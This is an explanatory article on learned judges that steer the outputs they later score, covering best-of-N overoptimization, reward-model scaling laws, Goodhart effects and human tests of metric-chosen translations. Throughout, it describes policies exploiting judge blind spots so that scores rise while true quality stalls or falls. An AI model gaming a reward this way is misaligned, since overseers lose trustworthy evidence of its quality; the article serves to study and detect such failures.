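# When a learned judge steers the outputs it later scores

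## What does it mean for a judge to score outputs it has steered?

A learned judge is a model that scores outputs, either its own or another model's. Developers use judges to help produce good outputs, for instance by having them pick the best of several drafts or supply the reward in training, and to evaluate the finished outputs. Often the same judge does both, so the outputs it evaluates depend on scores it gave earlier.

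Suppose a system answers mathematics questions by having a language model generate 16 answers to each one. A second model scores each answer between 0 and 1, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The developers publish the average of those highest scores, 0.9, as the system's quality, where a single answer per question had averaged 0.7. The selection step may have found better answers, but it may also have found answers that the second model overrates. Both would raise the published average, because the system selects the highest score whether or not the answer deserves it.

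A judge steers outputs when it influences them in any way, whether by selecting among them, guiding their generation, filtering training data or supplying a reward. If people then treat its scores as evidence of the outputs' quality, they create a self-confirming loop. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase for a narrower case, in which a model rewards its own confident mistakes during training. The same circularity arises when the judge is a separate model that only picks among drafts.

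### The models involved

The model that produces the outputs is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The judge can be any learned model that scores or ranks those outputs.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual way to train one. People mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and training adjusts the reward model until the difference between its two scores predicts their choice. The predicted probability that people prefer response i to response j is σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because only the difference matters, adding 5 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. A high score on its own therefore shows only that a response ranks above others, not that it is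 good.

A process reward model scores the individual steps of a solution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, note that a step's score can mean either that the step is correct or that the solution is likely to reach the right answer from there. These can differ, because a valid line of algebra may not help reach the answer.

A prompted judge is a general language model that developers ask for a verdict, with no special training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, shows the judge a problem and a proposed solution, asks whether the final answer is correct, and computes the score from how much more probable the model makes "Yes" than "No". Such a judge is reference-free, meaning it has no answer key to compare with. Machine translation has its own judges, called learned quality metrics, which rate a translation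 with or without a human translation for comparison.

Two kinds of training are common in this field. In preference training, developers start with pairs of responses, each with a marked winner, and either fit a reward model to the pairs or adjust the policy directly to favour the winners. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces outputs, a judge or a program scores them, and training updates the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

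### A metric that becomes a function of itself

Translation researchers have put the problem into a formula. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (2025), call it metric interference. An ordinary automatic evaluation has the form

q = M(x, h(x))

where x is the source text, h(x) is the translation that system h produces from it, M is the metric and q is the score. (Many metrics also take a reference translation as an input, which makes no difference to the argument.) The metric comes in once, at the end. If it has already influenced the translation, the evaluation becomes

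q = M(x, h(x; M))

and M is now a function of itself. Whatever M overrates, h(x; M) can contain more of, and M then overrates it a second time when it does the scoring.

Pombal and colleagues write the inner metric as M′ because it can differ from M. A different metric that shares M's errors causes the same problem, and translation metrics tend to share errors because their makers use similar data and architectures.

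The same problem occurs in information retrieval, where *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) calls it circularity. The paper's example is BM25, an old keyword formula for ranking documents. If the ten documents that BM25 ranks highest are defined as the relevant ones, a search engine that uses BM25 gets a perfect score. Nobody would accept that test, but the same circularity is harder to spot when a language model replaces the formula.

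Steering is direct when the judge acts on the outputs themselves at run time, as in the 16-answer system. It is also direct when an agent revises its work on a judge's advice. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), a system that writes and revises research papers, an AI reviewer's comments guide five rounds of revision, and the same reviewer scores each version. Steering is indirect when the judge acts through the policy's weights, which Pombal and colleagues write as h(x; θ(M)), where θ denotes the weights. The judge may have filtered the training data, or supplied the preferences or rewards that shaped the policy. Liu and colleagues survey three uses of reward models, of which guidance at run time is direct steering, while curating training data and rewarding the policy during reinforcement learning are indirect.

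Removing the judge returns a directly steered policy to its old outputs. The effects of indirect steering stay in the policy's weights, and a later user may not know which judge caused them. Dietz and colleagues warn that a search system can pick up an evaluator's tendencies in this way, through training data or shared heuristics, even when its developers have no contact with the evaluator's.

Pombal and colleagues expect direct steering to distort evaluation more than indirect steering does, and they test this in translation with data filtering and run-time selection. It is less clear that this holds for reinforcement learning, where a judge's scores can shape the weights over hundreds of updates.

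### Noise, blind spots and judges that move

Every judge makes mistakes. For the loop, the important question is whether the outputs can drift towards them.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of judge error. With random noise, the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct. For example, the judge might pass one wrong answer in five, however the answer is worded. A systematic error depends on what the output contains, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid it. A blind spot is a systematic error in the policy's favour, where the judge regularly scores a certain kind of output above its true quality.

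Wang gives an example in which Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy has to find how many they drew in all. Its solution correctly finds 5, 8 and 28, but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model several times the policy's size, accepted the solution with a score of 0.82. A single acceptance could be an isolated error, but if the judge keeps accepting tidy solutions with one wrong sum, that points to a blind spot.

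Some arithmetic shows why the distinction matters. Let a be the share of outputs that really are correct. Let FPR, the false-positive rate, be the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, and FNR the share of correct ones that it rejects. As Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, sets out, the judge's pass rate is then

p = a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a)FPR.

Suppose the policy is right half the time, and the judge has a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1. The judge then passes 55% of the outputs. After some training, it passes 69%. If the judge's errors are pure noise, its error rates have not changed, so true accuracy must have risen from 50% to 70%. The pass rate has risen by only 14 points, which understates the real gain of 20 but gets the direction right. If the policy has instead found a blind spot in the judge, accuracy could still be 50%, with the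 higher pass rate due entirely to the false-positive rate rising from 0.2 to 0.48. The judge's own figures would be the same in both cases.

Noise can still inflate scores in some settings. When a system keeps the highest of 16 noisy scores, it favors outputs whose scores were raised by chance, so the reported score tends to be too high. Scoring the winner again with fresh noise would remove that part of the inflation, but no amount of rescoring would remove the part caused by a blind spot in the judge.

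A blind spot can also be exploited only if the policy can produce outputs that trigger it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, calls a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The threshold is presumably lower for selection at run time, since only one of the 16 answers has to contain the trigger.

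Judges also differ in whether they change. A frozen judge keeps the same weights while it steers, but its error rate can still rise, as in the arithmetic above, because the outputs change. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes, in discussing the reuse of old feedback, that freezing the judge also freezes the range of data behind its verdicts, and the policy may leave that range. If it does, the judge's accuracy on last month's outputs is a poor guide to its accuracy on this month's.

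A moving judge is one that developers retrain along the way, or one that shares weights with the policy. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) traces the second kind to *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 method in which one model both writes and grades the responses. The hope is that the judge and policy improve together. But if a score rises from 0.8 to 0.9 under a moving judge, the two scores come from different versions of the judge and aren't directly comparable. Repeated retraining also may not produce an accurate judge. It may stop changing the judge at performative stability, where a model is already the best fit to the data that its own use produces, but a judge can fit those data well and still make errors elsewhere.

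### How the loop differs from reward hacking

Reward hacking, an older and broader idea than the self-confirming loop, occurs when a system raises its measured reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to measure. Egashira and colleagues treat training failures caused by systematic false positives as a special case of reward hacking. In the self-confirming loop, the observer also uses the faulty measure that supplied the reward as evidence that training worked.

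Hacking and the loop can each occur without the other. Suppose a team trains against a flawed judge but reports accuracy against exact answers. The policy may hack the judge, but everyone can see the accuracy stall, so there is no loop. (Egashira and colleagues work this way, tracking the flawed reward next to a true one throughout training.) Conversely, a judge may steer well and the outputs may really improve without any hacking, but if the team relies only on that judge's scores, it has no independent evidence of the improvement.

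*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes bias in a single judge as a static flaw, but when a generator repeatedly trains against that judge or keeps the drafts it scores highly, "the reviewer's biases become the generator's objective". If the judge favors confident phrasing or a familiar layout, the drafts acquire those features, and agreement between the two models grows while correctness does not change.

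### Why people build such systems anyway

One reason is that labels are scarce. Exact checking needs an answer key or a set of tests, but Tan and colleagues note that private document collections and industrial applications have few labeled answers despite having plenty of raw material.

Judging also tends to be easier than producing. Researchers call this the generation–verification gap, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes it as the working premise behind best-of-N sampling (draw N outputs, keep the one the judge scores highest) and much reward training. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares it to human memory, where picking a name from a list is easier than recalling it. A language model's verdict can be a choice between two words, while an answer is a long sequence that can go wrong at any step. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes a separate argument from search, that any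 checker can be turned into a generator by proposing candidates, testing each one, and stopping at the first that passes. An exact checker ensures that the result is correct, but the paper acknowledges that selection with an approximate judge raises the expected quality without guaranteeing anything.

Zhou disputes this premise. For most reasoning, recognising that something looks like a good solution is much easier than working through it to verify it. A judge that reads a finished solution without a reference answer may be doing only the easier task. If so, judging appears easy partly because judges are doing an easier job than their users intend. This argument seems right, but how much it matters depends on the judge and the task, and it does not make selection useless.

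Steering often improves outputs in practice. Pombal and colleagues cite several studies in which human raters preferred translations that a metric had helped to choose. Dietz and colleagues find that reordering search results with a language-model judge improves them by human assessment, but they call it invalid to evaluate the reordered results with that same judge. Both positions are sound, because a judge can help improve a system and still be unreliable for evaluating the result.

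### Independent measures and the judge–truth gap

Evaluating a steered system requires an independent measure of quality, one that was not used in the steering. Exact answers, executed tests and blind human ratings can all be used. Zhou uses what he calls a hidden anchor, which checks outputs against correct answers that the judge never sees and that are not used in training.

An independent scorer can still make mistakes. A program that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2" (an example from Gupta and Joshi), but if the program took no part in steering, the policy has had no chance to adapt to that fault. A scorer can also lose its independence without developers noticing. If they try ten versions of a model and release the one that does best on the held-out answers, those answers have helped steer the outputs.

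The judge–truth gap is the judge's reported success rate, or score, minus that of an independent measure on the same outputs. In the arithmetic above the gap starts at 0.05 (0.55 minus 0.50). If the policy really improved, it ends at −0.01. If the policy found the blind spot, it ends at 0.19, so the gap separates two histories that looked identical from the judge's side. Zhou breaks it into its parts:

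gap = (1 − a)FPR − a·FNR.

The gap can therefore never exceed 1 − a, the policy's true error rate. If a policy is right 95% of the time, the judge can overstate its accuracy by at most five percentage points. The two terms can also cancel, so a judge that wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects has a gap of zero, even though it may judge individual answers poorly.

For the 16-answer system, the check requires an answer key for a few hundred questions that nobody has used for anything else. The selected answers are marked against this key, along with one answer drawn at random from each set of 16. The accuracy of the selected answers minus that of the random ones is the gain from selection. The judge's pass rate on the selected answers minus their marked accuracy is the judge–truth gap.

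## Why does selection raise the judge's score faster than true quality?

The winning output in best-of-N selection usually scores high partly because it is good and partly because the judge overrates it. With the mildest kind of judge error, selection inflates the score but still improves quality. If the judge has a blind spot, stronger selection can improve quality at first and then push it below where it started.

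### How a winning score divides into quality and error

Write each score as S = Q + E, where Q is the output's true quality and E is the judge's error. Suppose that Q and E are independent, follow normal distributions (bell curves) and average zero. Among outputs with score s, the average error is then

s × Var(E) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The rest of s is quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a slightly more general version. The intuition is that a high total owes most to whichever part varies more. Since best-of-N looks only at the scores, the same division holds for the winner of any number of draws.

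If quality and error are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, then the score, which is their sum, has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5, above the mean. Half of that is error, so when the score rises by 2.5 standard deviations of quality, true quality rises by only 1.25.

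At N = 256, selection raises the judge's score by about 4.0 and true quality by about 2.0. Users still receive much better outputs than a random draw would give them, and more selection still helps. A large gap between the two gains therefore does not prove that selection did harm.

Decision analysts call this inflation the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value is, on average, worth less than its estimate. The paper proposed Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the average, and pulls less reliable estimates further. In the example, shrinkage halves every score, which turns the reported 2.5 into the correct 1.25. The same output still wins, because halving every score leaves their order unchanged.

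### When the errors are less well behaved

Quality keeps rising in this example because extreme errors are very rare and errors are independent of quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine the first condition in *Catastrophic Goodhart* by keeping only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold without limit. If the errors are independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare fast enough, true quality also grows without limit, provided it has no ceiling. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error, and the average quality of the selected outputs falls back to that of unselected ones.

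Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models whose scores seemed light-tailed, which suggests light-tailed errors. But they think real errors probably depend on quality.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow for that dependence. Let a be the variance of quality, b the variance of error and c their covariance, which is negative when worse outputs tend to get more flattering errors. Quality's share of a high score becomes

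(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They assume that quality varies more than error, which keeps this share positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. For example, when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, quality is a quarter point lower for each extra point of score. A judge that is right about nearly everything is more troublesome than this one, which would be useless from the first draw because picking the higher-scoring of just two outputs would lower quality on average.

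### A flaw in one output out of a hundred

Suppose that 1% of a policy's outputs have a flaw that makes the judge score them above all the others. Best-of-N returns a flawed output whenever at least one of its N draws is flawed, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. That is 15% at N = 16 and 92% at N = 256. A test on ordinary outputs would barely show the problem, because only 1% of them have the flaw.

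To add the flaw to the earlier example, suppose that a flawed output is one standard deviation worse than the average sound output. Quality and error still have equal variance among sound outputs.

| N | Equivalent rounds of best-of-4 | Flawed winners | True gain if the flaw did not exist | True gain with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 1 | 4% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 2 | 15% | 1.25 | 0.91 |
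| 64 | 3 | 47% | 1.66 | 0.40 |
| 256 | 4 | 92% | 2.00 | −0.77 |

The judge's score for the winner rises with each row, but the winner's true quality peaks at about N = 15. By N = 256, the winners are worse than random draws.

Training can reach the result in the bottom row without anyone drawing 256 outputs at once. Suppose developers draw four outputs per prompt, keep the one with the highest score, train the policy to imitate the selected outputs, and repeat with the new policy. After one round, each output is equivalent to the highest-scoring of four original draws, so the highest-scoring of four new outputs is equivalent to the highest-scoring of 16 original draws. After k rounds, each output is equivalent to the highest-scoring of 4^k original draws. Over four rounds, the flawed share rises from 1% to 4%, 15%, 47% and then 92%.

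In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) state the rule that best-of-N applied M times equals one best-of-N^M. They use this by repeatedly training a policy towards a small best-of-N, which gives the effect of a large N with little compute. They also warn that too large an N eventually overoptimizes the reward. A team that sets N to 4 could easily miss that four rounds amount to best-of-256.

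This arithmetic assumes that the policy imitates the winners perfectly, that nobody removes flawed winners, that the judge always puts the flaw first, and that every prompt carries the same 1% risk. Each assumption matters in its own way:

- **Imitation.** If each round moves the policy only halfway towards the winners, the flawed share after four rounds is about 30% instead of 92%. It passes 90% after eight rounds, so weaker imitation mostly buys time.
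- **Correction.** While the flaw is rare, a round of best-of-4 multiplies its share by almost four. A check on the winners has to remove more than three in four of the flawed ones before training for the share to shrink. With best-of-16 it has to remove more than 15 in 16.
- **The judge's preference.** If the judge falls for only half of the flawed outputs, a single selection returns a flawed output about 8% of the time at N = 16 and 72% at N = 256. If the flaw adds only a fixed bonus to a normally distributed score, very good sound outputs can still win. The flawed share then grows more slowly, though it still approaches 100% as N increases.
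- **The spread over prompts.** If one prompt in ten carries a 10% risk and the others none, the overall rate is still 1%, but best-of-16 returns a flawed output 8% of the time and no amount of selection can push that above 10%. Retraining could break this ceiling if the policy carries the flaw over to other prompts.

### Why asking the same judge again leaves the blind spot in place

Calling the judge several times on each output and averaging the scores reduces noise. Averaging k independent calls divides the variance of the call-to-call noise by k, but it does not change the part of the error that is the same on every call.

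If all the error in the 16-draw example is call-to-call noise, averaging four calls per output cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.25. The winner's reported gain falls from 2.5 to about 2.0, while the true gain rises from 1.25 to about 1.6. If the error is instead the same on every call, all four calls return the same score, so averaging improves nothing and an output with the 1% flaw still wins 15% of the time.

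Measurements suggest that the fixed part of a judge's error is often larger than the random part. In a test from *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, one judge scored the same outputs ten times. Its scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the quality being rated. Three different judges scoring the same outputs differed by 0.100 to 0.221. Some of that disagreement doesn't affect selection, because a judge that is equally generous to every candidate still picks the same winner. On faithfulness, for example, one judge averaged 0.898 and another 0.823. We can't tell from the disagreement which judge is right, but rerunning the judges could remove little of it.

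*CyclicJudge* (2026) statistically separates a judge's systematic bias from its random noise and finds that the bias does not average away with more test scenarios or more generated answers. Perfect consistency does not remove this bias either. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) cites a study that found no variation between runs of locally hosted judges at temperature zero, the setting that turns off random sampling. Since such judges have no call-to-call noise, averaging repeated calls would not remove their blind spots.

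### The rise and fall measured in 2022

Researchers had often seen quality fall under heavy optimization, but human ratings cost too much to measure the decline in detail. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold standard. They used its labels on pairs of responses to train smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected outputs with a small judge and treated the gold model's score as the true quality.

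To put different amounts of selection on one scale, they used the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original policy's. For best-of-N it is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 1.8 at N = 16 and about 10 at N = 60,000. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gain in gold score follows

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted for each judge. Quality rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. They chose this formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000. For reinforcement learning the best fit was R = d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that this second formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model.

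Larger judges and more training data gave higher peaks in true quality. Judges of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from selection because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors in the judge's scores cannot make true quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to outputs outside the range of the judge's training data. For instance, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the judge keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. In best-of-N, the original policy writes every candidate, so "outside the range" has to mean rare. A flaw in 1% of outputs is rare enough, because the judge may have seen few examples of it in training.

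One prompt in these experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At N = 10, the winning answer was a sponge, with a judge score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At N = 100, it was a rambling sentence about a tornado, which the judge scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. By N = 30,000, the winner was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts. "True quality" here means the gold model's score, and the gold model is also a learned judge. It scored the pothole above the sponge, the riddle's usual answer.

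The pattern has held up since. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the curves with open models and also trained judges on data with a quarter of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human raters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. Their answer is that the achievable true gain grows roughly as

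√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the KL divergence from the original policy. Once K passes log M, further selection has little reliable information to draw on. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. In their experiments a plain log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

### When decline sets in

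The formal account of 2025 explains the curve through the judge's ranking. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, replace each score by its percentile u among the policy's outputs, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let r(u) be the average true quality at percentile u. Best-of-N gives percentile u the weight N·u^(N−1), so the winner's expected quality is

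f(N) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

As N grows, the weight moves towards u = 1, and f(N) depends on an ever thinner slice at the top of the ranking. Khalaf and colleagues conclude that f either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, depending on the slope of r at the two ends. If quality rises with the judge's score at both ends, more selection keeps helping. If quality rises at the bottom and falls at the top, f(N) first rises and then falls, and they call the turning point the hacking threshold. If quality falls at the bottom and rises at the top, f(N) first falls and then recovers. If quality falls at both ends, selection is harmful from the start.

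The theorem does not hold for every bounded measure of true quality, because accuracy can change direction more than once as N grows. Suppose the outputs between the 50th and 95th percentiles of the judge's ranking are correct, as are those in the top 0.1%, and all others are wrong. Best-of-N accuracy then climbs to 76% at N = 4, drops to 9% at N = 80 and recovers to 95% at N = 3,000. The single turning point does follow if quality changes direction at most once along the ranking, as in the 1% example.

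One response to the threshold is to select less sharply. Soft best-of-N draws the winner at random from the N candidates, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 the judge's scores have no effect, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues reversed a judge's ranking within its top 5% of outputs. With a well-chosen λ, expected quality was about 10% higher than under ordinary best-of-N from around N = 50. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead penalizes answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) gives a variant of best-of-N that provably removes reward hacking when the goal is to win pairwise comparisons.

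Selection had mixed results in a robotics experiment. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately put errors into a simulator that scored up to 75 candidate movements at each step of a task. In one analysis, the number of unsafe movements chosen after the simulator had predicted they were safe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Yet across all 60 tasks and three kinds of error, the share of attempts completed safely rose from 43.8% without selection to 47.0% with 75 candidates. It reached 49.8% with an error-free simulator. Safe completion fell sharply on some tasks, but the researchers picked those tasks because they showed the effect. Softer selection added about four points under two kinds of error and one point under the third.

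### Choosing N with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the threshold, HedgeTune, starts from a sample of outputs that have both a judge score and a true score. It converts the judge's scores to percentiles, which gives an estimate of r(u), and then solves for the N at which a little more selection would neither raise nor lower expected quality:

∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + N log u)u^(N−1) du = 0.

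The solution, rounded to a whole number, is the N to use. A similar equation gives λ for soft best-of-N. The calibration is done once, without access to the policy's internal probabilities. But if the curve can turn more than once, a solution may be a low point or a peak that isn't the highest, so it is safer to compute f(N) over the whole range of interest.

For the 1% example, HedgeTune would return an N of about 15 if it had an accurate r(u). Estimating r(u) accurately takes a lot of data, because the right N depends on the outputs the judge ranks highest. A sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no flawed ones, in which case the estimate would give no reason to limit N. With 500 outputs, that chance is below 1%. Retraining the policy changes the distribution of outputs, so it requires a new sample.

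The true scores are harder to obtain. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language-model judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. If that second model also overrates the flaw, r(u) will appear to keep rising at the top, and HedgeTune will recommend more selection when it should recommend less.

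## What happens when the judge picks among finished outputs?

Machine translation offers unusually good evidence on this kind of steering because developers have used learned metrics to choose among translations for years, and researchers have paid people to mark errors in the chosen translations. Scores on the metric used to choose almost always rise. Whether the translations improve depends on how good the translation model already is and how many different metrics are used to choose.

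### How a metric chooses a translation

A translation model can produce many translations of the same sentence. Greedy decoding, the usual baseline, produces only one by taking the most probable next word at every step. The alternative is to sample many candidates at random and use a metric to choose one.

Quality-estimation reranking is best-of-N with a metric that scores each candidate against the source sentence.

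Minimum Bayes risk decoding (MBR) uses a metric that compares a translation with a reference. Nobody has a human reference at run time, so the candidates serve as references for one another:

1. The system draws n candidates from the translation model.
2. The metric scores each candidate, with every candidate in turn as the reference.
3. The system returns the candidate with the highest average score.

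In symbols, the winner is the candidate h that maximises

(1/n) Σⱼ u(h, yⱼ),

where u is the metric and y₁ to yₙ are the candidates in their role as references. Suppose there are three candidates, and the metric gives 0.8 for A against B, 0.4 for A against C and 0.5 for B against C, whichever of the two is the reference. Leaving out each candidate's comparison with itself, the averages are 0.60 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.45 for C. B wins because it is closest to the rest.

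Unlike reranking, MBR has a safeguard against bizarre candidates, which resemble few of the others and so usually get a low average score. But MBR treats a mistake that many candidates share as agreement, and its choice depends on how the metric measures similarity. Researchers also use MBR deliberately to expose a metric's weaknesses. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) points out that the computation needed grows with the number of candidates, N, for reranking and with N² for MBR. For 128 candidates, reranking requires 128 scores and MBR about 16,000.

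### The human test

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, drew 128 translations of each sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, and chose among them using several metrics in turn. One was MetricX, a learned metric on which lower scores are better. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding with MetricX cut the average MetricX score from 1.58 under greedy decoding to 0.66, even though the final scoring used human references. If taken at face value, this drop would mean that well over half of the errors had gone.

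People then rated translations of 400 source passages in each of six language pairs: English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili, and Chinese into English. They marked every error and its severity, which gave each translation an error score from 0 to 25. The same rater scored every translation of a given passage, so a strict rater couldn't put one system at a disadvantage.

Choosing with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. It was significantly worse in four cases, including MetricX on Chinese to English.

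These results are strong evidence against an assumption many researchers had made before this test, that a steered system could be evaluated safely with a different metric. Raters judged the translations chosen by MetricX-QE, the reference-free version of MetricX, to be worse than the greedy ones, yet six other learned metrics, including MetricX, scored them higher. The document-level reranking work has the same problem, because its reported gains are in scores from BLEURT, another learned metric.

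Single-metric decoding mostly hurt accuracy, which suffered in most language pairs, while fluency tended to improve in languages with plenty of training data. In one example, a customer asked whether an order had shipped, and the seller replied in Chinese that it hadn't yet but could ship in the afternoon. MBR with MetricX selected a fluent English translation that said the seller didn't have the item in stock yet. MetricX scored this translation as better than the greedy one, but the rater gave it 11 error points and the greedy one 1.

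### Why several metrics chose better than one

The best system in the human test chose outputs using a group of metrics, called an ensemble. Each metric ranks the 128 candidates from 0 (best) to 127 (worst), and the candidate with the lowest average rank wins. Using ranks avoids the problem of metrics having different scales and limits any one metric's influence on the result. With four metrics, a candidate that one ranks 0 and the others rank 100 averages 75, so it loses to a candidate that all four rank 10.

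The winning ensemble mixed learned metrics with older ones that count matching words or characters. It significantly beat greedy decoding overall and was the best system in every language pair except English to Hindi. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that each metric has its own biases and that combining metrics dilutes each bias. In the seller example, two other learned metrics, CometKiwi and COMET, scored the out-of-stock translation below the greedy one.

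This protection depends on the metrics making different mistakes. On Chinese manuals, greedy decoding had an average error score of 1.70, compared with 2.76 for MetricX-QE and MetricX used in sequence and 1.58 for the mixed ensemble. The samples for single types of text are small, so these figures only illustrate the point. An ensemble also doesn't always select the best translation. For the seller's reply, the mixed ensemble selected one with 2 error points, while MetricX-QE and CometKiwi, each used alone, selected translations with none.

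The whole test has limits of its own. It covers one translation model, and only one person rated each translation.

### Why an earlier experiment came out the other way

In a 2022 experiment, professional translators preferred translations chosen by BLEURT to those from beam search, which resembles greedy decoding but keeps several partial translations at each step. A conventional translation model with 375 million parameters generated 1,000 candidates per sentence, and BLEURT chose among them by MBR. From English to German, the translators' error score fell from 2.03 with beam search to 1.57 with one version of BLEURT and 1.66 with another. From German to English, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

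Kovacs and colleagues suspect that translation models have since become too good for this kind of selection to help much. The 2022 figures fit that explanation. The beam-search translations into German had five times the error score of a human translation, so there was a lot to fix. In the error categories where BLEURT made the most difference, it removed 96 major errors, 73 of them in terminology or style. By 2024, raters scored Gemini's greedy translations above the human references in all six language pairs. When a model already writes well, a metric that rewards good phrasing can improve its output less, and the metric's mistakes about meaning matter more.

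Metrics may also be less reliable on translations from newer systems. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026) compared quality-estimation scores with the final quality of translations that people had corrected. The metrics predicted quality better for weaker systems than for the best one, and better for conventional translation models than for language models.

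But selection can also make a weaker model's output worse. When the 2022 experiment used MBR with a model of 93 million parameters, the BLEURT score rose slightly, while the human rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6. Even with the larger model, reranking with either of two quality-estimation metrics raised that metric's score but lowered the human rating, from 4.47 to 4.05 with one and 3.44 with the other. Some of the chosen translations were unrelated to the source sentence. Selection seems to have worked best in between, when the candidates were good enough to converge on a sensible translation and the baseline still had obvious faults.

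The choice of metric may also be part of the explanation. Nobody rated BLEURT's choices in the 2024 test. Kovacs and colleagues estimated from the ratings they had that other metrics would not have done much better. But from English to German, where the 2022 gain was clearest, BLEURT's scores had a somewhat higher rank correlation with the raters' scores than MetricX's did (0.13 against 0.09). They also checked whether unfamiliar types of text were responsible and found no clear effect.

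The 2024 result does not hold everywhere, either. *Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) reports a small human evaluation in which language model translations chosen by a metric did better than greedily decoded ones. The evaluation focused on features that depend on context, such as pronouns and formality.

### How far steering distorts individual scores

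Pombal and colleagues looked at the translations one by one, because an average can hide which ones changed. They drew 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2-7B, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, and used one metric at a time for MBR. From English to Chinese, steering with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4. By a published rule of thumb, people would prefer a system with a 1.2-point lead more than 90% of the time. But chrF, which counts the character sequences a translation shares with the reference, fell from 43.2 to 39.8.

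A fall in chrF is weak evidence of harm, because chrF penalises any wording that differs from the reference. In the 2022 experiment, raters liked the outputs selected with BLEURT even though BLEU, a similar word-based measure, fell from 34.3 to 25.4.

Pombal and colleagues therefore compared steering with an improvement made without any metric. They replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with one ten times larger, using greedy decoding for both. COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of translations. When COMET steered the smaller model instead, the two agreed on about 63%, and COMET rose while chrF fell for about a third. Where chrF showed no change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. Without steering, people would normally prefer a system with a lead of that size 95% of the time.

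The same distortion appeared with human ratings in place of chrF, in data from a 2024 translation competition. This result is more important because it can't be explained by COMET measuring quality better than chrF does.

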